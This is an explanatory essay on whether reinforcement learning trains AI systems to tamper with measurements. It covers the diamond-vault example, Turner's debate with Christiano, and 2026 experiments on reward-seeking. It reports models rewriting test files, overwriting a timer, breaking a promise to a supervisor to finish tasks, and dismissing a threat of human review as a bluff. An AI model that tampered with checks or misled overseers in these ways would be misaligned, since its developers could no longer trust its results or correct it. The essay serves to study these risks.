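# Will Training Select for Tampering with Measurements? The Skeptical Arguments and the Replies

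## What is the worry that training selects for tampering?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by letting it act, scoring the result, and adjusting the system so that high-scoring behavior becomes more common. Developers use it for robots, game-playing programs, and the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. In a board game, the rules determine who won, but for most useful work the trainer has only measurements of the outcome that can be wrong, such as a camera image, the output of a software test, or a rating from a person who read the answer.

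Measurement tampering occurs when an AI system interferes with measurements so that they show a good outcome, instead of bringing that outcome about. For example, a coding system might rewrite a failing test so that it passes and leave the program broken. The worry is that training will favor such behavior, because training adjusts the system based on the measurements and has no other information about the outcome. Whether training will favor tampering depends on several conditions, and researchers disagree about most of them.

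### How reward changes a policy

The system being trained is a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or fragment of a word, so a full response is a long sequence of actions. Training changes the probabilities by changing the network's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine them.

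In each round the policy receives a prompt and produces a response, partly at random. Someone or something measures the response, a program turns the measurement into a number called the reward, and the training algorithm shifts the parameters slightly. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025), a paper on training language models, gives the basic rule for the shift, known as the policy gradient:

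∇J(θ) = E[ R(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x) ]

Here θ stands for the parameters, x for the prompt, y for the response, π(y | x) for the probability that the policy answers x with y, and R(x, y) for the reward. J(θ) is the average reward the policy earns. The gradient, ∇, is the direction of parameter change that raises a quantity fastest, and E is an average over prompts and the policy's own responses. Training takes a response the policy produced, finds the change in parameters that would make it more probable, and makes that change in proportion to the reward. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook-style survey, the update makes the whole sequence of actions more likely if the summed reward is positive, and less likely otherwise.

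Training raises or lowers the probability of a whole sequence. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that a language model's gradient is a sum of terms, one for each token's probability, so a single reward at the end of a response makes every token in it more likely, including those that contributed nothing. Trainers often subtract a baseline from the reward, ideally the average reward for that prompt. A response then gains probability only if its reward is above that average.

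A toy case makes the consequences easier to see. Suppose a policy can respond to a task in only three ways: do it honestly, tamper, or fail. Suppose also that one adjustable number per behavior sets how often it occurs (the usual "softmax" arrangement). The formula then reduces to:

push on a behavior = how often the policy tries it × (its reward − the average reward)

Suppose a policy does the task honestly 10% of the time, tampers 1% of the time and fails 89% of the time. The reward is 1 when the measurement shows success and 0 otherwise, so the average reward is 0.11. Honest work gets a push of 0.10 × (1 − 0.11) = 0.089, and tampering gets 0.01 × (1 − 0.11) = 0.0089. Both become more likely at the expense of failure, but the push on honest work is ten times larger because the policy tries it ten times as often. If the two frequencies were swapped, tampering would get the larger push. If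 the policy never tampers, the push on tampering is zero, however much reward it would have received. Unlike in this model, many behaviors in a real network share the same parameters, so strengthening one can change others that nobody rewarded.

Training tends to make behavior that earned more reward more common, which is called selection. Using this term doesn't imply that the system has any particular motive. The training formula has no term for what the system wants or for what happened in the world, so two responses with the same reward are treated the same even if only one of them completed the task.

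*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys the main sources of reward for language models. Developers may collect human judgments about which of two responses is better, train a second network to predict those judgments, and use its predictions as reward. They may instead have another AI model do the judging, or use an automatic checker such as a unit test, a small program that checks whether a piece of code gives the expected output. Wang and colleagues formally describe training in each case as optimizing an evaluator that stands in for the real objective but differs from it.

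### A diamond in a vault

The standard example of tampering comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on theoretical problems in AI safety. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an owner who keeps a diamond in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery. The machinery is too complicated for the owner to operate, so an AI system runs it. The core of the system is a predictor, a network that takes in the camera images so far and a proposed series of actions and outputs what the camera will show afterwards. People judge whether the predicted images look good, and another model learns to imitate their judgments. The system then searches for actions whose predicted images this model rates highly.

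People can follow what the system is doing when its actions are simple, but can judge only the picture at the end when the actions are long and intricate. That picture shows a diamond on its pedestal whether the system stopped the thief, replaced the diamond with a fake, or tampered with the camera.

The example does not depend on breaking into anything. In a grid-world version from ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, the diamond sits on a pressure plate that reports weight, and two cameras report the color of what is in front of them. A robot can push a diamond-colored object in front of each camera and an object of the right weight onto the plate. Each sensor then correctly measures the object placed at it, but together the readings give a false account of the diamond. As ARC puts it, the diamond no longer appears on the sensors for the normal reason, which is that it stayed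 where it was.

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, turned the vault into short computer programs. The vault is a list that starts out holding a diamond, and two pieces of code, a "protector" and a "robber", then act on it. The program then measures the greatest shine and the greatest hardness of anything in the vault, and checks whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one example, the robber's code removes the diamond, but the list already contains a rock that is just as hard. The protector's code has also replaced the functions that report shine and print the description with versions that always give the answers a diamond would. All three measurements therefore come out positive. Roger and colleagues call this a fake positive, and they call it a real positive when the diamond is still there. They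 wrote the building blocks of these programs by hand to test detection methods, so the examples show precisely what tampering is but not how often training produces it.

### Tampering and its relatives

Suppose the owner trains the vault system with rewards, and the system plays old footage of the diamond into the camera feed while the pedestal is empty. This is measurement tampering because the program that computes the reward works as written but receives false input.

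Or the system leaves the cameras alone, gains access to the computer that stores its score, and enters the highest possible value. The footage still shows an empty pedestal, but no measurement needs to look good because the system has overwritten the reward directly.

Specification gaming means satisfying the literal specification of a task in a way its designers did not intend, and it can happen even when every instrument works correctly. If the owner rewards the system for each intruder it stops, the system might unlock the door at night so that there are more intruders to stop. The footage and the count would both be accurate, but the owner would have rewarded the wrong thing. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collects real cases. In one of them, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's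 bottom face, and the arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it.

Another of their cases is harder to classify. A simulated robot hand, trained on human judgments of whether it had grasped an object, learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it seemed to be holding it. Krakovna and colleagues present this as gaming of human feedback, but it also looks much like tampering with a camera image. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) proposes a test that helps somewhat. The test looks at how the information that reaches the reward function relates to the features of the world that matter for the task. If the agent pushes that relationship outside its intended range, it is tampering. Designers expect a robot's camera image to change when it turns its head, but taping a picture of a diamond to the lens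 is outside the range. A self-driving car is also outside the range if it finds a bug in its GPS receiver, appears to be at its destination, and stops driving. Whether the hovering hand was tampering depends on which camera views the designers meant to allow, and they may never have decided.

Researchers define these terms differently. Everitt and colleagues use "reward tampering" for interference with either the reward function or its inputs. They distinguish it from gaming in general, but also describe tampering with inputs as a type of gaming. Krakovna and colleagues treat reward tampering as one part of the specification gaming problem. Roger and colleagues describe measurement tampering as a type of specification gaming in which the system subverts several measurements at once. *Proof-of-Use* (2025), a paper on AI research agents, uses "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" as synonyms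 and mentions reward tampering separately. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "reward hacking" for exploiting faulty rewards during training and "specification gaming" for exploiting faulty task descriptions after release.

"Reward hacking" is the most common umbrella term. Wang and colleagues apply it to everything from padded answers and flattery to rewritten tests. They class rewritten tests as "environment-level" exploits, along with reward tampering and tricks with camera angles. Readers therefore can't tell much about tampering from a reported rate of reward hacking unless they know which behaviors the researchers counted.

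### The Alignment Research Center's conditional argument

ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* gives the general argument behind the vault example. Powerful AI systems may rely on models that predict the results of actions. If people select actions because the predicted results look good, some of those actions will lead to good results and others will corrupt the measurements, and people may have no way to tell them apart. So if corrupting the sensors is easier than achieving the goal, people may unintentionally build very powerful systems that find creative ways to corrupt sensors.

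This claim is conditional and leaves open whether corrupting sensors is easier, which could differ from task to task. ARC adds that overseers (the people and tools that check a system's work) can repeatedly improve their measurements, and that the systems may then work well for a long time before they fail abruptly and disempower humanity. Paul Christiano has also described such a failure in a story.

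ARC intends the argument to cover both systems that plan and systems that have learned a policy, but tampering can arise differently in the two. The SmartVault plans by comparing predicted pictures. It could choose to tamper on its first day, without tampering ever having been rewarded, if that led to the best-looking picture. A policy trained by the rule described above has to acquire the behavior. Either it sometimes tampers during training and the reward strengthens the habit, or training on something else changes the shared parameters in a way that also produces tampering. ARC notes that a trained network might also learn to plan internally, using its own predictor, and it could then choose to tamper as the SmartVault does. But an argument about what training reinforces needs some steps that an argument about the SmartVault doesn't.

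### The premises

For a system trained by reward, the worry comes down to five premises.

1. **Tampering is available.** At some point in training the system can take an action that makes the measurements show a good outcome when there is none.
2. **The system tries it**, and does so often enough for reward to act on the behavior.
3. **Tampering scores at least as well as honest work**, on average and counting failed attempts, as long as nobody steps in.
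4. **Tampering escapes correction.** Overseers do not penalize it, or repair the measurement, often enough to undo the reinforcement.
5. **All of this stays true as systems improve**, and as the overseers' own methods improve.

If all five hold, training will tend to produce capable systems that tamper.

Whether tampering is available depends partly on engineering. A coding system with permission to edit its own test files can tamper with them, and locking the files removes that option. The argument also needs a separate premise that the system tries tampering, which researchers call exploration, because training can't directly reinforce behavior that never occurs, as the toy policy shows.

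Tampering can score "at least as well" as honest work in two ways. If it earns more reward, the reward favors it. If it earns the same reward, the result depends on which of the two was more common early on and on the training method's inductive bias, its tendency to find some solutions before others that score equally well.

Correction can work without being perfect, and the detection rate it needs depends on how often the policy succeeds honestly. The policy in the earlier example works honestly 10% of the time, tampers 1% of the time and fails otherwise. Suppose overseers give it a reward of −1 whenever they catch it tampering. If they catch half of all attempts, tampering earns 0 on average, which is less than the policy's overall average of 0.10, so training makes it rarer. If they catch one attempt in ten, tampering earns 0.8 and spreads. But if the policy already does the task honestly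 90% of the time and still tampers 1% of the time, its overall average at that same detection rate is about 0.91, so tampering becomes rarer even though it still earns 0.8. Detection rates also depend on the kind of tampering. Crude tampering is the kind overseers would usually notice, and subtle tampering is the kind they would usually miss. Penalizing crude attempts does not settle whether subtle ones become rarer or spread.

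The premise about improvement makes tampering a danger rather than a nuisance. A system that fakes a test result today wastes some of its developers' time. ARC is concerned with systems powerful enough that a false measurement could hide a catastrophe. For that concern to apply, the other premises must still hold, or begin to hold, once such systems exist.

Three objections challenge different parts of this list. The first is Alex Turner's argument that trained systems do not in general pursue reward. None of the premises includes the claim that the system wants reward, but many informal versions of the worry assume it, since a system pursuing reward would look for ways to tamper. If Turner is right, anyone who still expects the system to try tampering has to explain how else it would come to do so. The second objection is that tampering is usually harder to learn than the real task. This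 challenges the scoring premise, because with the skill a system has during training, its attempts to tamper would fail too often to earn as much reward as honest work. It also bears on exploration, since successful attempts would be rare. The third objection is that overseers would catch early, crude tampering and train it away, contrary to the premise that tampering escapes correction.

The two main replies to these objections defend the premise about improvement. One is that systems may come to know more than their overseers, and the other is that oversight may weaken over time. Someone who gives either reply can accept that tampering is hard to learn and easy to catch in present systems, but deny that this will remain true.

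## Do trained systems pursue reward?

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher with a doctorate in reinforcement learning theory, argues that trained systems do not generally pursue reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) calls a system a reward optimizer if it earns a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. For example, such a system would choose the reward that normally comes from eating pizza over eating the pizza without the reward. The definition concerns only what the system chooses, so a system can meet it without explicitly representing reward.

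Turner accepts that capable systems will probably care about reward to some degree, as some people do, but he expects other motives to dominate. In a 2023 note, he limited the claim to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as the training rule in the previous section. These methods do not build a model that predicts the results of actions.

### The trash-collecting robot

Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever it drops trash into a can. While the robot works, its network processes details like the position of the trash and the distance to the can, so training strengthens rules like "if there is trash in the middle of the view, grab it". After many presses, the robot has trash-related habits and, if it can plan, trash-related aims.

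Suppose the robot now learns that pressing the button would deliver the reward directly. Turner argues that this gives it no motive to press the button, because training has never strengthened a habit of acting for the sake of reward. He suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because "reward" makes people assume that whoever receives it must want it.

Turner originally wrote that reward reinforces the computations that led to it. He withdrew that wording in November 2022 because it is not always true of policy-gradient methods. The gradient may not change the parameters that did most to produce the response. His corrected claim is that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations, and in this way "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". This still supports the story of the robot, but less firmly, because an update could also build a new habit of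 pursuing reward if that habit would have favored the rewarded action.

The essay does describe how a reward optimizer could develop. If someone eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be, learning gives that thought some of the credit, and the person becomes slightly more inclined to act for reward. A policy that sometimes acts for reward could come to do so most of the time. Turner argues that nobody has explained why a policy would start acting for reward. Nobody worries that a robot collecting trash in a blue room will come to do so because it expects to see a blue wall afterwards, though the same process could produce that motive.

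### Selection, evolution and the button

One objection is that training selects for reward, whatever the robot was processing at the time. Turner accepts this but denies that it determines what the robot will pursue. Suppose a system gets reward if and only if it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Training then favors reaching the goal, and reaching red things, exactly as strongly as it favors getting reward, so a policy that pursues reward has no advantage over one that pursues red objects.

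He also compares training with evolution. Natural selection favored organisms that passed on their genes, but it did not produce organisms that aim to maximize genetic fitness. The comparison shows that a process can select for X without producing something that pursues X, but it gives no estimate of how often this happens.

A robot with aims other than reward might have a reason to leave the reward button alone. If it cares about putting trash in the can and understands its own training, it can foresee that pressing the button would train it to press buttons, so less trash would reach the can. Turner thinks most aims would give a robot a similar reason. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, adds that the robot might still seize the button to stop people from changing its aims. Pope calls this power-seeking rather than reward-seeking, but the owner would lose control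 of the button either way.

Some theorems do guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the highest reward. Turner discusses value iteration, an algorithm that keeps a table with an estimated value for every state of the world. It repeatedly passes the value of each state back to the states that lead to it, so a very large reward in one place eventually raises the value of every step on the way there. If taking cocaine produced enough reward, a system with this guarantee would have to cross the world to get some. But the guarantee requires more thorough exploration than any real system could manage, since one that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. Turner concludes that the theorems don't establish whether real systems will discover the button.

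He concedes that a robot that hit the button by accident early in training would become more likely to hit it again. He advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can understand what pressing it would do. The argument therefore relies on developers to prevent some kinds of exploration.

### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind the diamond example, replied in the comments on the essay. He agreed that trained policies are probably not pure optimizers of anything and that gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of parameters, does not find the best possible policy. But he argued that once a system understands the world well, a policy of choosing whatever it expects to lead to reward will tend to outperform one of trying to complete the task. He therefore expects gradient descent to favor the reward-directed policy over time.

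The toy formula from the previous section shows how little this requires. Suppose a coding system can write either the program the user wants or whatever it expects the tests to accept. On 96 tasks out of 100, the two methods give the same result, but on the other four the tests are faulty and reject the correct program. If the system uses each method half the time and never makes a mistake, writing for the user gets an average reward of 0.96 and writing for the tests gets 1.00. The push toward writing for the tests is then 0.5 × (1.00 − 0.98) = 0.01, which is small but favors the same method in every round.

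In Turner's example, the robot must do something unusual, pressing the button, before the reward differs from success at the task. Christiano pointed out that in practice the two differ all the time, because nobody has a perfect reward signal. Training can therefore distinguish a policy that follows the reward from one that follows the task, even if the system never discovers a rare action through exploration.

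Christiano also doubted that training can build only on thoughts a network already has. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, started with random parameters and learned to use the meanings of words. If gradient descent could find that, he saw no reason it could not also find reasoning about reward. If one policy scores better than another on the training objective, he considered that a strong initial reason to expect training to produce the better-scoring one, though he granted that this is not a theorem.

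Christiano found the evidence from humans weak. Because brains do much besides reinforcement learning, he thought little could be learned from the fact that people do not simply pursue their brains' reward signals. On evolution, he agreed that people are poor at maximizing genetic fitness, but said they seem to have a fairly strong desire for healthy, successful descendants. He expected further selection to strengthen that desire.

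### Raspberries and blueberries

Turner answered that Christiano had given a reason to expect training to find a reward seeker but had not traced the steps by which it would. In his maze example, a network learning to turn right when the exit is on the right has to compute where the exits and walls are, because the correct action depends on them, but it does not have to compute the reward number stored in the trainer's computer, even if it rises at every success. He thought GPT-3 was a poor comparison, because in ordinary text prediction the network is trained on the correct output each time, whereas reinforcement learning can only use the actions the policy happened to try.

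Turner then described an agent that has always received a reward of 1 for getting a raspberry and now faces a maze containing a blueberry worth 100. If the agent understands its training, it can foresee that eating the blueberry would make it pursue blueberries and neglect raspberries. It therefore stays out of the maze, and because training changes the agent only in response to what it does, the reward of 100 never affects it.

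The formula does give zero push to a behavior that never occurs, but the agent has to avoid the behavior almost perfectly for the push to stay negligible. Suppose the agent takes the blueberry once in a thousand trials and a raspberry otherwise. The average reward is about 1.1, and the push toward the blueberry is 0.001 × (100 − 1.1), or about 0.1. That is slightly more than honest work received in the earlier example, where the policy tried honest work a hundred times as often as this agent takes the blueberry. Language models choose their words partly at random during training, so a model that gives an action a low but nonzero probability will still take it occasionally.

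One commenter objected that Turner had imagined a very odd agent, one that can predict how a reward will change it but does not use its predictions to get more reward. The commenter argued that a sensible model-based agent, meaning one that plans with a learned model of its environment, would go for the blueberry. They offered to bet that EfficientZero, a program of this type, would do so, but no experiment came of the exchange. Another participant replied that such programs evaluate plans partly with a learned estimate of value, and that an estimate learned from raspberries might be too low for the blueberry. The first commenter accepted that this could happen in theory, but replied that every promising new plan is, like the blueberry, something the agent has not tried, and that EfficientZero would not work at all if it avoided such plans.

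Foresight could also lead a raspberry-loving agent to take the blueberry. Another commenter observed that if training keeps or discards whole policies based on their total reward, an agent protects its aims by scoring as highly as possible. If training instead adjusts each part of a policy based on what that part did, the agent protects its aims by avoiding the blueberry. An agent that takes the blueberry to protect its aims does not value it, but in training it would act much like one that does.

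Christiano's point about imperfect rewards is a stronger objection to the example than the argument over planning. Turner's agent can avoid a blueberry because it sits in a separate maze, but an assistant trained on human ratings has no way to avoid them, and on almost every task it could do slightly better by working out what the rater will like. One participant replied that training might still produce a task-directed policy, since features of the training method can favor it even if it earns slightly less reward. That is possible, but the outcome would then depend on inductive bias and on the size of the difference in reward. Turner's reason for avoiding the button applies best to rare and conspicuous opportunities, and much less to errors that occur throughout the training data.

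### A planner inside the policy

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, raised a different objection, that even a model-free training algorithm may produce a policy containing a procedure that models its situation and seeks reward.

Gwern's example is a machine with two levers, of which only the left gives a reward. A simple network that receives no input learns to pull left. If the experimenter stops training and moves the reward to the right lever, the network keeps pulling left, because it has only learned a habit. Suppose the experimenter instead uses the same algorithm to train a network with memory, shows it the history of its rewards, and moves the reward between the levers several times during training. If the reward moves again after training, this network pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times and then switches, even though its parameters are now fixed. It has learned to infer from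 missing rewards that the reward has moved.

Gwern concludes that even if an algorithm does not plan for reward, the systems it produces might. This defeats any version of Turner's argument that relies on the training method alone. It also weakens the blueberry example, because if a model-free method can produce an agent with enough foresight to avoid a reward, it can produce one with enough foresight to seek it. But the two-lever example does not show that a system would give up its task for reward, because its task is to pull the rewarded lever. The network in that example also receives its rewards as input, and many systems do not. Gwern accepts that the result depends on the environment, the data and the amount of computation, and that a model-based algorithm can produce a policy that does not pursue reward.

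### Turner's revision of December 2025

By 2025, language models had often cheated on programming tasks, and people asked Turner whether this proved him wrong. In December he answered that it did not. He wrote that almost everything observed so far was specification gaming, whereas his 2022 argument was about systems that raise the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the reward function. He cited as supporting evidence an experiment by Denison and colleagues in which a model almost never rewrote its reward function.

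The distinction can be hard to apply. In the discussion that followed, a commenter mentioned a model that was told to minimize a program's running time and overwrote the timer so that it reported zero. Another participant regarded the timer as an input to the reward function, like a camera, so the model had left the function itself untouched. On that view, the model tampered with a measurement, but whether a system needs to want reward to do this is a separate question.

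Turner withdrew one of his arguments. He had reasoned that a motive must take hold early to become a system's main one, and that a system early in reinforcement learning knows nothing about reward. People similarly learn to value their friends long before they hear about reward circuits in the brain. But developers first pretrain a language model by training it to predict enormous quantities of text, some of which discusses reinforcement learning. The model can therefore already reason about reward when reinforcement learning begins, and training can strengthen that reasoning. In the 2022 essay, Turner had said that he had not yet analyzed pretraining.

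Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, for two further reasons. Pretraining text contains the stereotype that clever AI systems chase reward, and a model may come to act it out. He also thinks it has proved easier than he expected to give a language model a chosen priority, so a developer who wanted a reward optimizer could probably make one, perhaps just by instructing a model to pursue reward. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce one spontaneously.

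To make the prediction testable, he listed what would refute it. Researchers would have to publish a result in which a system faces a clear choice between getting more reward without doing the task and doing the task without getting more reward. The system must choose the reward more than 70% of the time, across diverse tasks. The behavior must come from standard reinforcement learning, not from instructions to maximize reward or training on examples of doing so. The system must also try to influence the reward signal, for instance by altering the reward function or deceiving the process that assigns reward.

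A second prediction is that a model behaving this way is just imitating stories about misbehaving AI. To refute it, a result must pass the first test and also provide evidence that the behavior has another source. Researchers could repeat the result with a model trained on no text about AI, reliably remove the stereotype of misbehaving AI from the model, or show by analysis that reinforcement learning alone produced the behavior.

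The last condition of the first test makes the test narrower than the 2022 definition of a reward optimizer. A system that reliably chose reward over the task without ever tampering with the reward mechanism would meet that definition, but it would not refute the prediction.

### Tests on language models in 2026

Models sometimes write about reward while they work, but Turner warns against taking this at face value. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be using a loose expression for doing well, or copying how AI systems talk in its training text. It may also want reward, either as a means to something else or for its own sake.

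Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, avoid the problem by changing what a model believes about its grader, the automatic process that scores its work, and observing whether its behavior changes too. The team, from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, studied four checkpoints of o3, an OpenAI model released in 2025. The checkpoints are copies saved at different stages of a training run that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training.

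The researchers trained two copies of each checkpoint on invented articles, memos and manuals. The documents for one copy might state that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in the Python programming language, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents stated the opposite. The researchers then gave both copies programming tasks and calculated:

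gap = R(grader prefers f, users prefer not-f) − R(grader prefers not-f, users prefer f)

Here f is a feature such as comprehensions, and R is how often a copy's programs have it. A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference. The documents have to give the grader and someone else opposing preferences, because a model that learned only what the grader likes might infer that users like it too. The documents never show an AI system acting on these preferences, so the model has no behavior to imitate.

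Across 14 programming evaluations, the average gap in the grader's favor grew from the early to the late checkpoints, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two of those other parties against each other. The gap in the grader's favor grew clearly on short Python tasks, but results were mixed on realistic programming exercises. Højmark and colleagues considered several other explanations, including that later checkpoints absorb the documents better, and found that none accounted for the trend. However, all of this evidence comes from a single training run, and most of it from short tasks.

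They also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then could finish its programming task only by breaking the promise. One set of documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other set reversed the two. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time after learning that it rewards honesty. The figures for the early checkpoint were 40% and 24%. The late checkpoint showed a similarly large difference in a second test, where it could falsify reports.

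The 87% figure is above Turner's threshold, but it does not measure the choice he described, because a model that breaks the promise both completes the task and gets the reward, and gives up only its honesty. The reverse condition, in which the model believed that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished, comes closer. The model usually did not make the edit that would have finished the task. But a model that cared about honesty would have done the same, and the researchers suspect that the documents made honesty more prominent in both conditions. Neither condition measured attempts to influence the reward signal.

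*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a related post from 2026, describes a simpler test that matches Turner's choice better. The prompt specifies one kind of number, but a stray field hints that another kind will earn reward. The late o3 checkpoint followed the hint more often than either the early checkpoint or the o3 that OpenAI released. It did so even when the experimenters encoded the hint in Brainfuck, an almost unreadable programming language. It still followed the hint some of the time when the prompt said that this would be misaligned, or that humans would review its reasoning. In some of those cases, the model reasoned that the threat of review was a bluff. It did not follow the hint when the experimenters labeled the field as a cost or a loss, so it was not copying whatever number it saw.

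Here the model does give up the stated task for a supposed reward. But the tests were variations on one artificial prompt rather than diverse tasks, and the model may have mistaken the stray field for the real instruction. It also never tried to change how anyone computed the reward. A commenter on the post argued that a model with a hidden long-term aim would not have exposed itself so readily, so this one was probably just pursuing reward. The experimenter replied that the model's tangled reasoning allowed almost any interpretation, and that a model could learn to pursue reward by habit even if it had first done so for some other purpose.

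Two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, trained to cheat come closest to meeting Turner's last condition. Redwood used reinforcement learning on programming tasks and rewarded any solution that passed the tests, and both models learned to rewrite the test files. Højmark and colleagues measured how strongly these models sided with the grader on whether to use comprehensions or loops. The average gap was 86 percentage points for the model based on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original. For the model based on Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. These models do interfere with what determines their reward, but the experiment measured their programming style and did not offer them a choice between reward and a completed task.

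None of these results meets all of Turner's conditions, so they do not refute his first prediction. They do not refute his second either, because it requires everything the first does. They do count against a broader reading of his essay, that reinforcement learning gives a model no particular tendency to act on what its grader rewards.

### Which steps hold for pretrained language models

Turner is still right on the central logical point that nothing in the definition of reinforcement learning makes reward the policy's goal. Anyone who expects a trained system to seek reward needs a further reason, such as imperfect measurements or a habit learned in pretraining.

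The story of the robot does not apply well to pretrained models, because it depends on a learner whose activity has nothing to do with reward, and a pretrained model can reason about graders from the start. Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Fable 5, as Højmark and colleagues report them, suggest that this reasoning can affect results. The model internally represented environments that were easier to exploit differently from harder ones, and the difference grew during training. When researchers suppressed its representation of the grader, its behavior changed and it earned less reward. In Turner's maze, by contrast, a representation of the reward process would not have helped the network.

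The argument about correlates holds only where the correlation is nearly perfect. If every correct program passes the tests and every incorrect one fails, training cannot distinguish a model that wants working programs from one that wants to pass. Each faulty test gives training some basis for distinguishing them. The variety of modern training may also favor reward-seeking, as Turner acknowledged in 2022. If a system has to solve mazes and write sonnets, both tasks can strengthen a motive to get reward, while a motive specific to one task gets support only from that task. He added that the same training selects just as strongly for doing the tasks, so variety alone does not settle whether systems pursue reward. Højmark and colleagues regard tracking the grader as a strategy that works in many environments, and expect more reinforcement learning to make it more common.

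The analogy with evolution applies less well to language models than to Turner's robot. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could not strengthen thoughts about it. But a language model is trained on text about reward and graders before it receives any reward. This difference is important by Turner's own account of how motives form.

His argument that a system would avoid the button assumes that the system already has stable aims other than reward, understands its training and can control what it tries. This may be true of a capable future model that gets a rare chance to seize its reward. But the argument gives little reason to rule out a gradual drift toward pleasing the grader, because that drift can begin before a model has any settled aims to protect.

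Even when training produces a motive connected with scoring, the model may not be pursuing reward in Turner's sense. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a wider family of aims that training could favor for similar reasons, including being deployed and getting each separate action reinforced. These aims are simple and work across many kinds of training. Turner could be right that a model with one of them would never choose to overwrite a stored reward, but the model could still attend closely to whatever its overseers measure.

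## Can training produce tampering in a system that does not want reward?

Even if Turner is right that ordinary reinforcement learning does not produce systems that pursue reward for its own sake, most of the worry about tampering still applies, because all five of its premises can hold for a policy that never reasons about reward.

### Tampering as a habit

Turner's robot learned to put trash in a can because a person pressed a button whenever it did so. Suppose the person now watches the room through a camera and presses the button when the floor in the picture looks clean. One day the robot happens to push a cardboard box into a corner and against the camera's lens. The cardboard is about the color of the floor, so the person presses the button. Training makes pushing boxes into that corner slightly more likely, just as it did with picking up trash. After enough presses, the robot covers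 the camera whenever it finds a box, though it may have no idea what the camera is for.

Turner explains that the robot ignores the reward button because training never strengthened pressing it. By the same reasoning, this robot will cover the camera, because training did strengthen covering it.

A language model can pick up a similar habit. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), which summarizes the study described above, gives the example of a model that adds a skip instruction to every difficult test. The model could learn this as a narrow rule without reasoning about how its reward is computed.

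*Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a 2026 post by the AI alignment research group Geodesic, shows how such a habit can win even when honest work has a large head start. In its toy model, which does not represent motives, the policy can attempt a task honestly, hack it or fail. Honest attempts earn an average reward of 0.8 because the policy can solve only 80% of the tasks, while the hack always earns 1.

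A policy that works honestly 90% of the time, hacks 1% of the time and fails otherwise has an average reward of 0.73. By the formula from the first section, the push on honest work is 0.90 × (0.80 − 0.73) = 0.063, and the push on the hack is only 0.01 × (1 − 0.73) = 0.0027. Honest work therefore spreads first, replacing failure. But once the policy works honestly 99% of the time and hacks the other 1%, the average is 0.802, slightly above the 0.80 reward for honest work. The push on honest work is then about −0.002 and the push on the hack about +0.002, so further training slowly replaces honest work with hacking.

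With exact updates, this model always reaches the highest-reward behavior if training lasts long enough. Real training estimates each update from a limited number of attempts, so the outcome also depends on chance. In Geodesic's simulations, runs from some starting points stayed honest throughout under exact updates, but a few runs from the same points found the hack early and learned it when updates were sampled.

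*Rate or Fate?* (2026), a paper on training with unreliable checkers, reduces a similar contest to one number:

J = share of good answers the checker accepts − share of bad answers it accepts

J is the rate at which a checker accepts good answers minus the rate at which it accepts bad ones. If J is positive, bad answers die out, and the good answer that was most likely at the start wins. If J is zero, the probabilities don't change, and if it is negative, bad answers take over. A checker that accepts 90% of correct programs and 20% of incorrect ones has a J of 0.7, but training can still favor tampering if the checker also accepts 99% of programs that come with rewritten tests. J between correct programs and tampered ones is then −0.09, so tampering wins if the policy ever tries it.

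### Four systems and one camera

Motive still affects what a system does in situations that training did not cover. Four different systems could run the diamond vault. One wants the diamond kept safe, one wants the camera to show a diamond, one wants reward, and one has only habits. A system "wants" something here if it reliably chooses actions that lead to it, including in unfamiliar situations. As long as the camera is accurate and out of reach, all four guard the diamond. The table shows what each would do if it could hold a photograph of the diamond in front of the lens.

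| What the system wants | What it does when it can cover the camera | When it earns less reward than it could |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond kept safe | Leaves the camera alone | When the diamond is lost and a photograph would have hidden this |
| A picture of a diamond | Covers the camera if that is the surest way to get the picture, even if nobody is computing a reward | When overseers penalize covering, or base the reward on something else |
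| Reward | Covers the camera if it expects the picture to determine its reward and does not expect to be caught | When it misjudges how overseers compute the reward |
| Nothing in general (a bundle of habits) | Covers the camera if training strengthened covering in similar situations | When the situation is unlike those it has practiced |

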